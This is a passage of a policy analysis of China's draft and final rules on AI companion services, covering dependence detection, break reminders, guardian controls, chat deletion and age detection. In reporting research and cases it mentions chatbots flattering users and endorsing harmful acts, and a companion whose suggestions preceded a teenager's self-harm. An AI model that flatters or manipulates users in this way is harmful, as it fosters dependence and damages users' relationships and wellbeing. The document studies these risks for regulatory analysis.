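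Even a fairly good detector could wrongly flag many users as dependent. Suppose a service has 1 million registered users, the size at which Article 21 of the draft requires a safety assessment, and 2% of them are dependent. A detector that catches 80% of dependent users and wrongly flags 10% of the others would identify 16,000 people correctly and 98,000 wrongly, so only about one in seven flagged users would be dependent. These rates are invented, but any detector for an uncommon condition has this problem. A false flag matters little if it triggers a pop-up, but much more if the provider restricts the account.

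A serious objection to detecting dependence is that the provider has to monitor intimate conversations to do it. A user may have told the companion about an affair, an illness or abuse at home because nobody else was listening. 董 and 汪 point out that information about a person's mental state is usually private and legally sensitive, and that mishandling it could lead to intrusion and misuse. Xin worries that an AI that can identify emotional weak points can also use them to prolong the conversation. A sales team could also use the safety team's dependence scores to identify users who are unlikely to cancel.

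Monitoring may drive away the people it is supposed to help. 李 (2026), in *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位*, another China Youth Daily report, quotes a teacher in Tianjin who says pupils confide in AI partly because it won't tell their parents what they say. Li Yihang already avoids the mainstream apps, which refuse many of his questions, and uses obscure ones with fewer limits. If he learned that a well-run app was scoring his dependence, he would have another reason to avoid it.

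Article 11 requires providers to protect users' privacy when detecting dependence. Article 14 requires encryption and access controls for conversation data, and Article 15 bars providers from training models on it without the user's separate consent. Providers' systems already process each message to answer it, so detection may not require new data. Some warning signs, such as session length and time of day, can be detected without reading the conversation.

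This answers only part of the objection, because encryption protects users from outsiders and the provider itself makes the assessment. The draft does not specify how long a provider may keep a dependence score, which employees may see it or whether the marketing department may use it. 董 and 汪 propose mental-state assessments too, but they would forbid commercial profiling and differential pricing based on them, and would let users challenge a result and have a person review it. The draft could have included the same safeguards for dependence scores.

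Article 13 of the final Measures, which replaces Article 11 of the draft, requires providers to identify safety risks while protecting privacy and personal information, but no longer requires them to assess how dependent a user is. Article 10 still requires them to be able to warn about excessive dependence, and Article 18 requires a reminder whenever they discover it. A cautious provider will probably keep some form of detection, but a less scrupulous one could avoid looking for dependence and then argue that the reminder requirement didn't apply because it had discovered none.

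### Reminders that the companion is an AI

Article 16 of the draft requires providers to make it obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. They must also display a pop-up or similar notice at first use, at each new login and when they identify excessive dependence or a tendency towards addiction.

Liu Xiaochun, the law professor who argued against simply blocking children's use of AI, told Xinhua that such notices should appear when users begin to confuse a virtual bond with a real relationship. This makes sense for small children. According to the 2026 People's Daily article *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？*, younger children in particular may mistake a chatbot for a real and trustworthy friend.

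Many older users already know that they are talking to a machine. Li says that the AI never interrupts or judges him and remembers every topic they have discussed. Those are reasons to prefer it to a person, and a notice that it is a machine doesn't refute any of them. The notice may work as a small interruption for a user like him, but it won't give him new information.

The final Measures drop the pop-ups at first use and at login. Article 18 keeps a general duty to inform users and the special reminder for those who show signs of excessive dependence. Users soon start dismissing frequent notices, so fewer notices may get more attention. But the special reminder now depends even more on the provider's ability to identify overly dependent users.

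### The two-hour reminder and California's three hours

Article 17 of the draft requires providers to show a pop-up or similar prompt to pause when someone has used the service continuously for more than two hours. Usage time, unlike dependence, is easy to measure, but the draft doesn't define "continuously", so it is unclear whether a ten-minute meal break restarts the count. It is also unclear whether the prompt must appear again after four hours.

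The final Measures settle the second point by requiring the reminder every two hours. They also soften the message, so that providers must tell users to pay attention to how long they have been on the service. Providers can do this in the chat itself, so a companion could deliver the warning in character, perhaps as an affectionate remark about the time. That might make users more likely to listen, or less likely to notice that it was a warning.

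| | Draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | No "design goal" of replacing social contact or inducing dependence (Article 9) | Same for "service goals" (Article 10); ban on excessive catering to users (Article 8) |
| Detection | Assess emotions and degree of dependence (Article 11) | Identify safety risks (Article 13) |
| AI reminder | First use, new login and signs of excessive dependence (Article 16) | General notice; special reminder for signs of excessive dependence (Article 18) |
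| Long sessions | Prompt to pause after two hours (Article 17) | Reminder every two hours to mind the time (Article 18) |

Singer and Sheehan compare the two-hour prompt with a similar one in California, which appears after three hours. A more important difference than the extra hour is that *SB243*, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires the reminder only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator must tell other users that they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

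If a 15-year-old chatted without a break from 7 p.m. to 11:30 p.m., the draft would require a break reminder at 9, and the final Measures would require reminders at 9 and 11. California would require one at 10, but only if the company knew the user's age. A teenager who had registered as an adult would get no break reminder in California but would still get both under China's final Measures. The Chinese rule covers all users, so it avoids the difficulty of checking ages.

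California's legislators considered a broader rule. The version of the bill that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2025 required notices for all users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people at slot machines. The legislature later removed the clause on rewards. That clause was closer to Article 9 of China's draft than anything in the enacted law, and arguably clearer, because it described a technique that an engineer could find in a product.

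Nobody appears to have established that chatting becomes harmful at two hours, or at three. A reminder that users can dismiss is also much weaker than the compulsory closing times for games, whose effect is itself uncertain. The reminder's main merit is that it inconveniences users very little, even if it doesn't work.

### What Chinese pupils report

The most quoted Chinese evidence on minors is a survey by Sun Hongyan's team at the China Youth and Children Research Center. It covered 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and municipalities between June and August 2025. News reports have repeated one result in particular, that more than 20% "only want to chat with AI" and do not want to talk to real people.

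The reports disagree about whom the 21.5% describes. Xinhua and *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?* (帅, 马 and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster, present it as a share of the minors surveyed. The article in 人民日报 gives a related figure, 46.4%, as a share of pupils who use AI, and in the same sentence gives the 21.5% as a share of "children".

Only 61.7% of the pupils used AI. Yet Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, reports that 71% of respondents used it for homework, which is impossible unless the 71% refers to AI users. Zou also reports that nearly one in five pupils used AI regularly, so if 21.5% of all pupils wanted to talk only to AI, they would outnumber the regular users. All these answers probably come from the pupils who use AI, which would make the percentages considerably smaller as shares of the whole sample.

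| Answer | Reported share | Share of all pupils, if the base is AI users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI for homework | 71.0% | 44% |
| Turn to AI instead of people when troubled | 46.4% | 29% |
| Chat with AI or tell it their feelings | 35.2% | 22% |
| Only want to chat with AI, not real people | 21.5% | 13% |

Thirteen per cent is still a lot of children, but the answers may not mean quite what they appear to. More pupils said they turned to AI when troubled than said they used it to chat or share feelings, although the first group ought to be part of the second. The team may have worded the questions differently, or some pupils may have agreed with a statement that only roughly fitted them. A 10-year-old who ticks "I only want to chat with AI" after a quarrel may be playing with friends the next day.

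The survey is therefore better evidence of appeal than of dependence. The result closest to dependence, which 帅 and colleagues report, is that over 20% felt anxious because they had used AI too much, but this relies on the pupils' own assessment.

By age group, the wish to talk only to AI was most common among primary pupils, at over 24%. It reached 51.2% among pupils with poor relationships with their teachers, nearly 30 percentage points higher than among those with good ones, according to 李. This is a correlation from a single round of questions, so the cause is unclear. Children who get on badly with teachers may turn to AI for comfort, heavy AI use may make them withdraw, or trouble at home may cause both. Sun recommends that families spend ten minutes a day listening without judging, which suggests she sees poor relationships as at least part of the cause.

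Surveys give different figures for how many pupils use AI. The China National Academy of Education Sciences surveyed more than 320,000 pupils in the same summer, and 人民日报 reports that 85.6% had used AI for homework, almost double the share in Sun's survey. The 85.6% figure apparently covers pupils in central and western China. Differences in region and wording may explain some of the gap.

In an American survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. Zimmermann writes in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that many of the daily users said going without it would be hard. Asking about going without AI measures dependence more directly than asking how much children like chatting, but a child who would miss AI mainly for homework has a different problem from Li's.

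Doctors see the more serious cases. A therapist at Beijing Anding Hospital told People's Daily that noticeably more adolescents who rely too heavily on AI chats had come to the hospital in recent years. One 15-year-old girl kept mentioning a very important friend, and her doctor learned only after repeated questions that the friend was an AI. Cases like hers show that severe attachment occurs, but not how often, or whether chatbots caused the distress that brought these patients to hospital.

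### How flattery can encourage reliance

Experiments provide better evidence of cause, but the main ones tested adults. Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone.

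The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants. Some participants received flattering advice about a conflict with another person, and others received advice that was more likely to challenge them. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single exchange, those who were flattered were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

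Because the researchers assigned the type of advice at random, the flattery very probably caused these differences. The experiments also suggest that an AI companion could gradually replace friends by making quarrels with them harder to mend and then being more pleasant to talk to. A secondary pupil in Henan told 李 of a similar attraction. After a falling-out in which everyone around her thought she was at fault, she went to the AI because it took her side unconditionally.

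"Dependence" in the paper's title is a strong word for what the experiments measured, which was whether people wanted to use an adviser again, not whether they were unable to stop. The participants were adults, and the researchers did not follow them for months to see whether they lost friends. The study gives good support to the ban on excessive catering in the final Measures, but much less to any particular method of detecting dependent users.

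### A four-week trial with adults

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They used separate questionnaires for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and the draft rules would have benefited from separating these too.

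Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. This held across all the groups, and it is the result people usually cite against AI companions. But participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether more use made them lonelier or lonely people chose to talk more.

In the randomised comparisons, voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded at high levels of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, yet tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. People can apparently become dependent on a chatbot while asking it for practical advice. This is a problem for the Chinese rules, which cover services because they are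 emotional, and the final Measures exclude most services that offer only practical help.

Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial can't show whether two hours is a sensible time for a reminder. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the drop.

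杨 mentions a longer Finnish study, which covered nearly 2,000 chatbot users over two years and also found mixed effects. AI companions could ease loneliness, but long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression. Here too, people who were already becoming depressed may have been the ones who continued.

### Loneliness and older users

The evidence of benefit is strongest for short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025), by the group that also studied the farewells, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The effect recurred each day during a week of use. The participants were adults in general, and a week is too short to show whether they later saw less of their friends.

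Most of the evidence on older people concerns robots. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of people aged 55 and over, six of which were randomised trials. Six of the nine tested social robots, two voice assistants and one a digital human on a screen. Loneliness fell significantly in six studies, particularly those with robots. The three studies without a clear effect often involved short or infrequent use.

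*The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson et al., 2013) reports an earlier randomised trial with 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand. Half of them had sessions with Paro, a furry robot seal, over 12 weeks, and they became less lonely than the residents who followed the usual programme. Unlike a chatbot, Paro can't tell a resident that her children don't understand her, or remember what she said about them last week. A robot in a care home also tends to bring people together, which a chatbot on a private phone does not.

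New York State's Office for the Aging made a much larger claim on weaker evidence. It announced in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95% among older people who used ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion that it had given to more than 800 residents. The programme had no comparison group, and the people who kept using the device were probably those who liked it. ElliQ is much more like Chen's speaker than Paro is, so a proper trial of ElliQ would be more useful to the CAC than another study of Paro.

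The review by Yang and colleagues covers research published up to January 2024, so it includes little about companions built on today's language models. It also examined loneliness, and a device can relieve loneliness while making its user dependent. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults form emotional attachments to AI more readily because it is always available, patient and compliant. That is plausible, but for older adults it rests mostly on expert judgement. A trial could test it by giving AI companions to isolated people of Chen's age, recording how often they saw or phoned their families, and then removing the companions for a month.

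## Minor mode, guardian consent and parental control

The draft relies heavily on parents to keep children from becoming dependent on an AI companion. Parents' powers come mainly from Article 12, and Articles 14 and 15 add rules on the child's data.

### The settings in minor mode

The first paragraph of Article 12 names three settings: a switch into minor mode, regular "reality reminders" and limits on how long a user can spend on the service. Providers may add others. Like the CAC's 2024 guidelines for phones, the draft lets the user set the time limit, so either thirty minutes or three hours a day would comply.

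The draft does not specify how often a child must see a reality reminder or what the reminder must contain. The name suggests a message that the companion is not a person, though a prompt to go outside or go to bed might also qualify.

Article 12 makes these settings available to "users" and does not require a parent's password to change them. The CAC's 2023 proposal for phones was stricter, since a child would have needed a parent's verification to leave minor mode. A sensible provider would add a password anyway, because a child could otherwise remove a time limit set by a parent.

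### What the guardian agrees to and controls

The second paragraph of Article 12 requires a guardian's "explicit" consent when a provider offers a minor an emotional companionship service, so a pre-ticked box would not be enough. But the draft does not specify how a provider should check that the person consenting is the guardian. A child who knows the code to his mother's phone could approve his own request. It is also unclear whether one parent's consent is enough if the other objects.

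The guardian can then:

- receive alerts about safety risks in real time;
- read a summary of how the child uses the service;
- block particular characters;
- limit the time the child spends on it;
- prevent top-ups and other spending.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about which services need these controls. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) treats them as part of minor mode, which every covered service must have. Singer and Sheehan connect them with companionship services. The Chinese wording supports the second reading, because it puts consent and controls under the same condition. On that reading, a general chatbot covered by the draft would have to offer a time limit, but not necessarily one that a parent could set from another phone.

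It is unclear how much the summary would reveal. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "summary information about minors' use of the services", while Singer and Sheehan describe it more broadly as a summary of chat records. Under the narrower reading, a mother might learn that her daughter used the app for 70 minutes after midnight and talked to two characters, which would give her a reason to start a conversation. Under the broader one, she might learn what her daughter said in confidence, such as that she talked about a boy in her class and wants to live with her grandmother. The draft's wording fits the narrower reading better but does not rule out the broader one.

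Alerts raise the same difficulty, because the draft does not define "safety risk". A provider worried about penalties might send an alert after every despairing message, and the parent would learn the content of the chats even if the summary contained only statistics.

Blocking a character works only if the child cannot replace it. On an app where users create their own characters, a child can recreate a blocked one under a new name. Blocking a whole type, such as all romantic characters, would be more effective, but Article 12 mentions only particular characters. Spending is the easiest to control because the provider always knows when someone is trying to pay.

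### Sharing, deletion and the yearly audit

Under Article 14 of the draft, a provider may not pass a user's conversations to a third party without the user's explicit consent or a legal basis. If it collected the data in minor mode, it also needs the guardian's "separate consent", meaning consent to that particular use of the data, which a company cannot obtain through its general terms. The guardian requirement depends on the mode, not the user's real age, so it does not help a 15-year-old registered as an adult.

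Article 15's rule on training data requires the user's separate consent but doesn't mention guardians. A company would therefore need a parent's agreement to send a 16-year-old's chats to an outside firm, but only the teenager's agreement to train its own model on them. It is hard to see why a 16-year-old should be competent to make the second decision but not the first.

Article 14 also lets users delete their chat history and lets guardians ask the provider to delete a minor's. Guardians can do this without giving a reason, whatever the minor's age, and the provider doesn't have to warn the child or wait before deleting the history.

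Finally, Article 15 requires a yearly audit of whether the provider handles minors' personal information lawfully. The provider can do the audit itself or hire a specialist. Under Article 26, the provincial cyberspace office reviews the results each year. The 2024 Regulations already require the same audit and, as Eduverse's *China — Regulations on the Protection of Minors Online* notes, a report to the regulator. The audit might reveal that a company kept children's chats for too long or shared them without consent, but it would not test whether a companion had told a child to stop seeing her friends.

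### The clash with the Personal Information Protection Law

The draft's single threshold of 18 is hard to reconcile with the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a guardian's consent only under 14. Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2021) renders Article 44 of the Law as giving individuals the right to decide how others handle their data, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

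This does not make the draft's consent rule unlawful, because the Law covers handling data and Article 12 of the draft covers using a service. A country can let 16-year-olds control their medical records and still forbid them to buy alcohol. But with an AI companion the two are hard to separate, because using one consists largely of telling it personal things.

Both sets of rules in Article 14 of the draft concern data. The article requires a guardian's separate consent only for sharing a minor's data, so Geopolitechs overstates the draft when it argues that a company collecting data from a 16-year-old in minor mode would need separate consent from both the teenager and the guardian. A company would need both to share the data, because Article 23 of the Law requires the individual's own separate consent before a company passes data to another.

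Requiring consent from both the parent and the teenager is inconvenient for the company but doesn't harm the teenager, because the chats stay where they are if either refuses. Deletion is much harder to settle, because if the parent wants the chats deleted and the teenager wants to keep them, no decision can satisfy both.

### A 16-year-old and years of chats

Geopolitechs describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and has no other outlet for stress. A parent decides that the teenager is addicted and emails the company, asking it to delete everything.

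Suppose the teenager is a girl who started using the companion at 13 and has told it about her exams, her parents' divorce and a friend who stopped speaking to her. Her father sends the email. Article 14 of the draft entitles him to make the request and gives her no way to stop it.

She could reply that the Personal Information Protection Law supports her position. Article 47 requires a company to delete data if, for example, it no longer needs the data, has ended the service or has broken the law, or if the individual withdraws consent. She is still using the app and has not withdrawn consent. The article also recognizes other grounds for deletion set by laws and administrative regulations, but the draft is neither.

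However, her father has a stronger basis than the draft. Article 72 of the Law on the Protection of Minors requires companies to act promptly when a minor under 18, a parent or another guardian asks them to delete the minor's personal information, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. He would probably win even without Article 14 of the CAC's draft.

She also has some arguments under the same Law. Article 63 forbids anyone to destroy or unlawfully delete a minor's letters, diaries, emails or other online communications. It also forbids parents to read them, except on behalf of a child too young to have legal capacity (generally under 8) or in an emergency that threatens the child's safety. Her chats are much like a diary, since no other person took part in them. But a deletion that Article 72 requires is presumably lawful.

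Before making a decision that affects a child's rights, parents must hear the child's opinion and consider the child's real wishes, taking account of age and intellectual development, under Article 19 of the Minors Protection Law. China Justice Observer's *Minors Protection Law of China (2020)* (2020) gives the wording in Chinese and English. An AI company doesn't have to ask whether parents have consulted the child, and parents could easily say that they had.

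The company could reduce the damage by checking that he is her guardian, telling her about the request and giving her a few weeks to respond. She could use that time to save the chats, because Article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives individuals the right to copy their data. When ByteDance closed the companion feature of its Doubao chatbot, it gave users three months to move their data before permanent deletion, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

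Deleting the chats would also do little to address the father's worry, because his daughter could start a new conversation the same evening, probably more upset than before. Limiting her time or blocking a character would affect her future use, and he could reverse either if it went badly. If the companion had encouraged her to hurt herself, deleting the chats would destroy the best evidence of it.

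A parent has a much better case for deletion when a 7-year-old has told a chatbot the family's address, or when the child is embarrassed and wants the chats gone too. The draft could have kept the right for such cases and required more than a parent's request when an older teenager objects. In the UK, for example, children have the same rights over their data as adults, but how these rights work in practice can depend on a child's age and understanding, according to *What data protection rights do children have?*, guidance from the UK data protection authority (ICO).

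### The argument for guardian control

The argument for giving guardians these powers has three premises:

1. Minors judge the risks of AI companions poorly.
2. Their guardians judge those risks better.
3. Guardians will use the controls.

If any of these is false, the controls will either do little or put the decision in the wrong hands.

The claim that minors judge the risks poorly has some support. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* mentions a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestions. A child in that position may not see that the chatbot is the problem, because it also comforts them.

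One case cannot show how often this happens. Adults can also judge AI poorly, and those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a flattering chatbot more. The premise is convincing for a 7-year-old who thinks the character is alive, but much less so for a 17-year-old who may understand the technology better than her parents do. Article 19 requires a child's wishes to be weighed according to age and development, which implies that judgement improves well before 18, yet the draft sets a single threshold.

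Guardians have an advantage over both the child and the company because they can see changes that usage logs don't record, such as a child giving up basketball or falling asleep at breakfast. The Law on the Protection of Minors also requires them to attend to a child's psychological and emotional needs (Article 16) and forbids them to let a child become addicted to the internet (Article 17). It would be odd to impose these duties on guardians without giving them the means to carry them out.

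But parents who know that something is wrong may not know what to do about it. A parent who blames the app for a child's silence may remove the only thing the child talks to and do nothing about bullying at school. If the parents of Li Yihang, the 16-year-old from Sichuan, blocked his AI companion, they would still be too busy to listen to him.

The premise fails when the family is the source of the distress. A 15-year-old whose father beats her might tell an AI companion that she wants to run away. The provider's system would detect a safety risk and, as Article 12 envisages, alert her guardian in real time. If her father is the guardian on file, he would learn that she has told someone, and possibly what she said. The draft makes no exception for this case. A girl who knows how the alerts work will say nothing, so the system will miss later risks.

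Singer and Sheehan cite a related warning from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum. The draft requires a human to take over conversations about suicide, and Daum fears that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Her father's appearance would be more dangerous for this girl than a stranger's.

The CAC could have let providers send such alerts elsewhere. Under Article 11 of the Law on the Protection of Minors, any organisation has the right to report harm to a child to the police, the civil affairs authorities or the education authorities. Certain bodies in close contact with children, such as schools, must report it, although a chatbot company probably isn't one of them. Requiring providers to alert one of these authorities whenever a child describes violence at home would protect the girl better than the draft does. She has few places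 to take a complaint herself. China has no children's ombudsperson or commissioner, according to the international law firm Bird & Bird.

The easiest premise to check is that guardians will use the controls, and Fang, Wu and Yang report discouragingly low take-up of minor mode. Parents who supervise closely are also the most likely to use new controls, so the children who get the least attention at home may benefit least.

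Requiring consent partly avoids this problem because a child cannot lawfully start until a guardian agrees, so a parent who never opens the settings still blocks access. But agreeing takes only a few seconds, and a tired parent may do it to end an argument. After that, protection again depends on someone looking at the summaries.

Millions of Chinese children live with grandparents while their parents work in another city. Article 22 of the Law on the Protection of Minors requires these parents to entrust the child's daily care to a capable adult, but the parents remain the guardians. A grandparent who sees the child awake at midnight may therefore have no access to the controls. But an app is one of the few ways a distant parent can set a bedtime, so the controls could be unusually useful to these families if providers let guardians share them with the caregiver at home.

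The argument is strongest for blocking payments, which requires no insight into a child's mind and usually involves the parents' own money. Setting a time limit requires a little more judgement, but a bad limit is easy to correct. Reading about a teenager's conversations or deleting them requires the most trust in the parent and can do the most harm if that trust is misplaced.

### What the final Measures changed

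The five departments that issued the final Measures removed several of the guardian's powers over older teenagers.

| | Draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian's consent to use | Emotional companionship services, for all minors (Article 12) | All permitted human-like AI services, for children under 14 (Article 14) |
| Guardian's controls | Real-time alerts, summary of use, blocked characters, time limits, no spending (Article 12) | Alerts, overview of use, blocked characters, spending limits, according to age group (Article 14) |
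| Sharing data from minor mode | Guardian's separate consent as well as the user's (Article 14) | No special rule for guardians (Article 16) |
| Deleting chat history | User or guardian (Article 14) | User (Article 16) |
| Audit of minors' data | Every year (Article 15) | As other national rules require (Article 17) |

The five departments probably changed the consent threshold to match the Personal Information Protection Law, since Article 17 of the final Measures repeats that Law's consent rule. They also extended the consent requirement to more services. For a 13-year-old, the draft required consent only for emotional companionship services. The final Measures require it for any human-like AI service that minors are allowed to use, a category that excludes virtual partners and relatives. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, describes the consent as "explicit", but that word does not appear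 in City-Yuwa's translation of Article 14.

Under the final Measures, a 14-year-old, the age of the boy in the Florida case, can use a permitted companion without a guardian's consent. Parents can still use parental controls, which every covered service must now support because the final Measures dropped the category of emotional companionship services. The list of guardian controls no longer includes time limits, but minor mode still has a time-limit setting, and Latham & Watkins expects providers to keep identified minors in that mode.

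The controls must now suit the needs of different age groups, which partly answers the objection to treating a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. But the final Measures neither define the groups nor specify what a parent should see at each age. A provider could give the parents of a 9-year-old a detailed overview and those of a 17-year-old only the number of hours, or make almost no distinction. An industry standard may eventually settle this. The Cyber Security Association of China already has a voluntary standard for generative AI in general, *Cybersecurity technology — Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), which ByteDance's Douyin unit and Alibaba helped to draft.

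The final Measures give teenagers less protection over training data than the draft did. Article 16 requires separate consent only for training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. This still covers everything a child under 14 types, because the Personal Information Protection Law classes all such data as sensitive. It also covers a 15-year-old's chats about her health, but may not cover her chats about a quarrel with a friend.

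Removing the guardian's deletion right changes less than it seems to, because other rules still provide one. For children under 14, the CAC's 2019 rules on children's data require companies to delete data at a guardian's request, according to AppInChina's translation. Covington's *CAC Releases Regulation on the Protection of Children's Personal Information Online* (2019) lists a guardian's withdrawal of consent among the grounds for deletion. For older teenagers, Article 72 of the Law on the Protection of Minors still applies, and Article 34 of the 2024 Regulations governs how companies must handle such requests. Article 37 of those Regulations also still requires the yearly audit.

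The 16-year-old's father can therefore still email the company to request the deletion, citing the Law instead of the Measures. Article 16 now expressly lets his daughter copy her chat history, so she could keep the text even if she lost the companion. If she objects to the deletion, the company still has no rule for deciding between them.

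## Recognising that a user is a minor

Minor mode and parental controls protect children only if the provider treats them as children. Article 12, paragraph 3 of the draft therefore requires providers to be able to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. A provider that suspects that a user is a minor must switch that user to minor mode and offer a way to appeal.

### How much suspicion is enough

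The draft requires a provider to switch a user to minors' mode when it suspects the user is a minor, so it does not have to prove the user's age first. Mayer Brown's English summary (2026) refers to users "identified" as minors, which suggests a higher bar, while the CTILS summary keeps the word "suspected". Both describe the switch as automatic, but the Chinese text does not, so an employee could review doubtful cases first.

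The draft does not specify how strongly a provider must suspect that a user is a minor, which method it should use or how many mistakes it may make. A user who mentions homework could be a pupil, a teacher or a parent. The draft also sets no deadline for deciding an appeal and does not specify what proof a user must offer. Article 20 requires providers to publish response times for complaints and reports, but it does not mention appeals.

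The final Measures settle some of this. Article 14 requires "effective measures" to identify minors, so a provider can no longer comply by having a detection tool that it rarely uses. In City-Yuwa's translation, the word "suspected" no longer appears, and the provider must act once it has identified a minor, either by switching the user to minor mode or by taking other measures under national rules. Article 12 requires providers to ask users their age, and Article 21 extends the published response times to appeals. Latham & Watkins list "mandatory age verification mechanisms" among the new safeguards, but Article 14 leaves the method to the provider.

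### What each method can establish

The simplest way to identify minors is to ask users their age. The Cyber Security Association of China's voluntary standard suggests a pop-up in which users enter their date of birth, choose an age band or state whether they are minors. This identifies children who answer honestly, but a child who knows that answering "under 18" will remove a favourite character has a good reason to lie. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), a test by the app of a Guangzhou newspaper, found that the lowest age a user could enter on some services was 18, so minors could not give their real age.

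An identity check is far more precise, because a Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth. But a child can enter someone else's number, as with online games. 澎湃新闻's *媒体评13岁女孩乙游充值近3万元* (2026) describes a 13-year-old in Ningbo who secretly registered for a romance game with a parent's identity card and spent nearly 30,000 yuan over several months. Matching her face against the photograph on the card would probably have stopped her.

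Unlike face matching, face estimation software estimates a person's age from a picture and does not need to identify the person. KQED's *Send Pics?* reports that Roblox, a game platform popular with children, asks users for face images to check their ages. The method should easily distinguish a 9-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which is where the law draws the line, because faces change little in a year and people mature at different rates.

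Providers can also infer age from behaviour, such as what users write and when they log in. YouTube estimates age from account activity, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube might card you to prove you’re over 18. VTubers are worried* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes automatically giving the teenage version of the chatbot to anyone the company's system estimates to be under 18. Inference yields only a probability, but it can continue after login, so it may detect a child using a father's verified account.

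Age is unusually hard to infer on companion apps because many users role-play. A detector that reads only the words could mistake a 30-year-old woman writing as a schoolgirl for a minor, or a 14-year-old writing as a chief executive's wife for an adult. Login times might help. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, suggests in Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) that platforms look for accounts active mainly after school and in the holidays. Teachers keep the same hours, so he sensibly proposes a warning or a second check for such accounts instead of an immediate switch.

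### An invented example

Suppose a companion app has one million users, 8% of them minors. Its detector catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These figures are invented.

The app switches 72,000 of the 80,000 minors to minor mode and misses the other 8,000. It also switches 46,000 of the 920,000 adults. Adults therefore make up 39% of the 118,000 people in minor mode, even though the detector classifies 95% of adults correctly.

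The provider can change this result by moving the threshold. A typical detector scores how likely each user is to be a minor, and the provider chooses the score at which it acts. The table adds two more thresholds, also with invented rates.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors switched | Adults switched | Adults as share of those switched | Minors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
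| High | 70% | 1% | 56,000 | 9,200 | 14% | 24,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 72,000 | 46,000 | 39% | 8,000 |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 77,600 | 138,000 | 64% | 2,400 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 16,000 more minors and flags 36,800 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 5,600 more minors and flags another 92,000 adults, or about 16 for each extra minor. The last few minors look most like adults, so catching them means flagging many more adults.

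Whether 16 adults are too many depends on what happens to them. If an adult can correct the mistake in two minutes, a low threshold may be worth it to keep a 12-year-old out of a sexual role-play. But some mistakes could be hard to undo. Minors who registered as under 18 told Beijing Daily that they could not change their status later, and one found that the AI characters from earlier conversations had disappeared. For an adult, losing a companion of several years this way would be more than an inconvenience. A provider could reduce the harm by keeping the characters and chats until it has decided the appeal.

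Minors can also use the appeal to get back to the adult version. If an appeal requires only a name and an identity number, a child can enter a parent's. If one in ten of the 72,000 minors did this, 7,200 would return, and the number of unprotected minors would almost double, from 8,000 to 15,200. A provider therefore needs stronger proof for an appeal than for an ordinary registration, which makes appeals more intrusive for adults it flagged by mistake.

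### What the published tests measure

The real error rates of Chinese companion apps could be higher or lower than these. Chinese newspapers have tested many of the apps, but they recorded which apps had a check, not how many users each check classified correctly. Tubefilter reported that YouTube expected its system to make mistakes and prepared a way for adults to correct them, but this does not show how often mistakes occur.

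A useful test would cover a large group of users whose real ages the testers knew. The testers would report missed minors and wrongly flagged adults separately, because a detector that classified everyone as an adult would be 92% accurate in the invented example but miss every minor. They would also report results for each year of age around 18. An average error of two years in estimating age from faces, for instance, would be harmless for a 40-year-old user but would make the estimate almost worthless for a 17-year-old.

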